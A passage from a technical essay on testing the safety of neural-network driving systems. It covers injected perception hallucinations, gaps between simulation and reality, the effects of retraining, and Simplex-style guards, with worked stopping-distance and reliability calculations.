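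Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, took the true positions of other vehicles from a simulator and changed them before the planning software received them. They call the results hallucinations, and they used six types:

- missing a real vehicle
- adding a vehicle that didn't exist
- hiding everything in one region
- rotating the vehicles' positions
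- scaling their distances up or down
- delaying the information by about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds

The simulated car had to cross a junction through a stream of five vehicles that had the right of way. The team ran the scenario 18,356 times, 9,661 of them with hallucinations. Every type of hallucination significantly increased the odds of a collision except scaled distances, which did reduce the gap to the nearest vehicle.

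The delays show how a modest error can become dangerous. Vehicles on the crossing road travelled at up to 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second. At that speed, a vehicle moves almost 9 metres in 0.58 seconds, so the planner could be aiming for a gap that has already closed.

Because the researchers injected the effect of a mistake, their results apply to any camera or network that makes the same mistake. DriveFI can also imitate mistakes in this way. Jha and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which the car ahead changed lanes, and Tesla's Autopilot then accelerated and recognised the next vehicle too late. They say that others attributed the crash to a design problem rather than a broken part, and that DriveFI can recreate similar situations.

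The results don't show how often a trained network would make these mistakes. Nascimento and colleagues set the probability of a hallucination themselves, at values from 1 to 50 per cent, instead of using a network's measured error rate. In some runs, the software made one random draw at the start, so 1 per cent meant one affected run in 100. In others, it made a new draw every 14.5 milliseconds, so 1 per cent meant a hallucination about every 1.5 seconds.

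As with hardware faults, engineers need this frequency to turn injection results into an accident rate. They can estimate it by running the network on labelled images, but they have the fewest images of the rarest situations. In the CUBICS results, for example, the foggy images contained only 22 people.

The pattern of mistakes matters as much as their average rate. Suppose the network misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in each image and receives ten images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person for a full second is one in 10 billion. But if the network always misses people carrying plywood, more images may not help. A test that deletes pedestrians independently in each image would then make the truck look much safer than it is. Nascimento and colleagues include both intermittent hallucinations and ones that last a whole run. The mistakes of real networks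 probably fall somewhere between the two.

### Gaps between the tests

Every fault model is incomplete, but the gaps matter more for a learned controller because test results are harder to extend to nearby cases. The urban vehicle in Uriagereka and colleagues' study calculated part of its steering command by multiplying its sideways error by a fixed number. If engineers shift the GPS position by 10 centimetres and then by 20, they know a shift of 15 will produce an initial command between the first two commands.

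A neural network offers no such guarantee. Changes to an image that a person would barely notice can alter what the network recognises. Attackers can exploit this, and Nascimento and colleagues cite work in which deliberate manipulation of sensor data made driving systems miss objects or misplace them. If the truck detects a pedestrian with 10 per cent of the lens covered in mud and again with 20 per cent, it could still fail at 15 per cent, or with the same amount of mud in a different place.

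Formal verification can fill some of these gaps. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that verification tools can now handle networks of the size often used for control and perception. Each proof applies to a specified set of inputs. For example, engineers might prove that no brightness change of up to 2 per cent makes the network miss the pedestrian in one recorded image. The proof would cover every brightness within that range, which no test campaign could do, but it would not cover a different pedestrian or street.

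All four injection studies in this section took place in simulators, so their results may also not hold for physical systems. A network trained on photographs may respond to details of computer-generated images that a person wouldn't notice, so it may fail in the simulator and work on the road, or the reverse. Tian and colleagues point out that contact forces, sensing and controller timing can also differ on a physical robot. Nascimento and colleagues avoid the image problem by altering vehicle positions instead of images, but only because they aren't testing a trained network.

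Engineers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by creating the same fault in both. Suppose the network misses 30 of 200 pedestrians with mud on a real lens, but only 6 of 200 in matching scenes with simulated mud. The simulated fault is then much too easy for the network, and thousands more runs with it won't correct the error.

### Retraining

Retraining can change every weight in a network at once, whereas changing one function in an ordinary program leaves most of the code the same. Change-impact analysis therefore helps little within the network, because engineers can't identify a part that the retraining didn't affect.

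A retrained network can also perform better on average but worse in particular cases. Suppose the old network misses 100 pedestrians in a set of 10,000 and the new one misses only 60. If the old network also missed 45 of those 60, the new one misses 15 pedestrians that the old one detected. An old injection run that relied on detecting one of those 15 is no longer evidence about the truck.

Search results expire in the same way. Schmedding and colleagues rank weights by their values and gradients, both of which change during retraining, so engineers have to identify the 50 most important weights again. DriveFI's predictions come from simulated runs of one version of the driving software and may be wrong for the next version.

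The old evidence may be worth very little after a controller is retrained. In the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, engineers who were 90 per cent confident that the new release was no worse than the old one needed about 1,350 new runs. If retraining reduces that confidence to 50 per cent, the same formula requires about 3,860. The zero-failure rule requires only 2,995 runs for a system with no history, so the old results save no testing.

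Zheng and colleagues suggest using contracts, which are explicit conditions that a component's output must meet, to limit the retesting. A contract might set a maximum error for the estimated distance to each vehicle. If the new network meets the same contract as the old one, engineers may not need to verify the rest of the truck again. They still have to show that the new network meets the contract, including when its inputs are faulty.

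### Training on the test faults

If the network fails when mud covers the lens, an obvious remedy is to add muddy images to its training data. This may well make the truck safer, but it also makes the muddy images a weaker test. If the simulated mud is always a black rectangle, the network may learn to cope with black rectangles and still fail with real mud, which is brown, blurred and irregular.

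Reserving some of the images for testing doesn't solve this, because the reserved images contain the same black rectangles. A better test would use a kind of mud that the network wasn't trained on, made with different software or photographed on a real lens. Engineers could also reserve an entire fault type, for example by training the network to handle mud and delayed images, then testing it with a cracked lens.

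The reserved faults can lose their value as evidence even if nobody trains on them. Suppose the engineers train 20 versions of the network and keep one that handles all 299 reserved faults. By the zero-failure rule, a perfect score normally supports a coverage of 0.99. But if all 20 versions have a coverage of exactly 0.99 and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single version. The engineers therefore need a fresh set of faults to test the version they choose, and another set if they use those results to choose again.

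### Testing a guard instead of the network

Engineers can avoid many of these problems by basing the safety claim on something simpler than the network. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which the learned controller drives while a monitor checks whether the situation is still safe. If it isn't, a simple, verified backup controller takes over. The system can also use a shield, which blocks or alters individual unsafe commands but otherwise leaves the learned controller in charge.

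The truck's monitor could use a rule based on stopping distance. Suppose the truck is travelling at 25 metres per second, the backup can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and up to half a second can pass before the brakes act. In the worst case, the network commands full throttle during that time, accelerating the truck at 1 metre per second squared. The truck then covers 12.6 metres, reaches 25.5 metres per second and needs another 25.5²/6 = 108.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to hand over to the backup before the clear road ahead shrinks to 121 metres.

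To test this guard, engineers disconnect the network and inject commands in its place. They might command full throttle, turn the steering as far as it will go, repeat an old command or send nothing. A flipped weight, a muddy lens and an unfamiliar pedestrian can affect the truck's movement only through the commands that the network sends. If the guard keeps the truck safe whatever the command, engineers can support that claim without listing every mistake the network could make. The commands are also much simpler than the network's inputs, since a command may consist of just three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake, while an image contains millions of pixel values.

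Random commands are a weak test because they tend to cancel out. If the injector steers left or right at random ten times a second, it has about a one in 500,000 chance of steering the same way for two seconds. A consistent push to one side is far more dangerous. Engineers can search for the worst sequence of commands, much as DriveFI searches for the worst moment. Because the guard is simple, they may also be able to calculate all the positions the truck could reach within a given time, which is called reachability analysis. Injection then tests whether the real system meets the assumptions of that calculation, such as the half-second limit, even when the processor is busy.

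This evidence can still apply after retraining, because the new network has to send its commands through the same guard. But a larger network may take processor time from the monitor and delay the handover, and the new network may trigger the guard more often. Suppose the old network triggered the guard once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails on one demand in 1,000. The rate of unhandled errors is then 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the retrained network triggers the guard ten times as often, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵ per hour even though the guard hasn't changed. How often the guard intervenes would therefore be a useful safety performance indicator.

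### What the guard depends on

The stopping-distance rule works only if the monitor can measure the clear road. If the monitor relies on the network's list of objects and a pedestrian is missing from that list, the monitor will miss the pedestrian too. Zheng and colleagues warn that reasoning can be correct about a wrong model of the world. The monitor could measure distances directly with the lidar, but a frozen lidar might then mislead both the network and the monitor. Tests that inject only bad commands won't reveal this failure, because the sensors work throughout. Engineers also need to inject a bad command and a sensor fault in the same run.

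A simple lidar monitor may also react to things that the network correctly ignores, such as spray from another vehicle. Each false alarm could stop the truck on a motorway, where a stationary truck is a hazard. The operator might feel pressed to make the monitor less sensitive, which is how practical drift often begins.

The guard's model of the truck can also be wrong. Suppose the brakes have worn from 3 to 2.7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier example, but the monitor still hands over at 121 metres. With half a second of full throttle, the truck now needs 133 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h, even though the monitor followed its rule. The injection tests therefore need to include worn brakes, heavy loads and wet roads.

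The backup has to be safe from every state in which it might take over. Hard braking may be safe on a straight, dry road but cause a skid in a fast bend or halfway through a lane change. The monitor has to hand over control before the truck reaches a state from which the backup can't recover. To test this, engineers should inject commands that push the truck to the edge of what the monitor allows and make the handover there, because handovers during ordinary driving test only the easy cases. For some systems, a safe backup is hard to design. An airliner, for instance, can't stop in midair.

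OpenPilot relies on a human driver as its backup, so its low accident rate in the bit-flip experiments depends on the driver responding in time. Nascimento and colleagues note that people who supervise automated vehicles often respond late and become less vigilant. In Uriagereka and colleagues' steering tests, even a driver who took over in one second would have been too late.

A guard can also enforce only the rules that engineers can express and measure. Distance, speed and force are relatively easy to measure, but many dangers depend on what an action means. When Tian and colleagues reviewed 15 papers on robot safety, 38 of the 81 pieces of evidence they kept concerned dangerous contexts, such as a robot obeying a harmful instruction. A guard that checks speed and force would let a robot hand a knife to a small child if it moved slowly and gently. Recognising the knife and the child would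 probably require another trained network, which engineers would also have to test.
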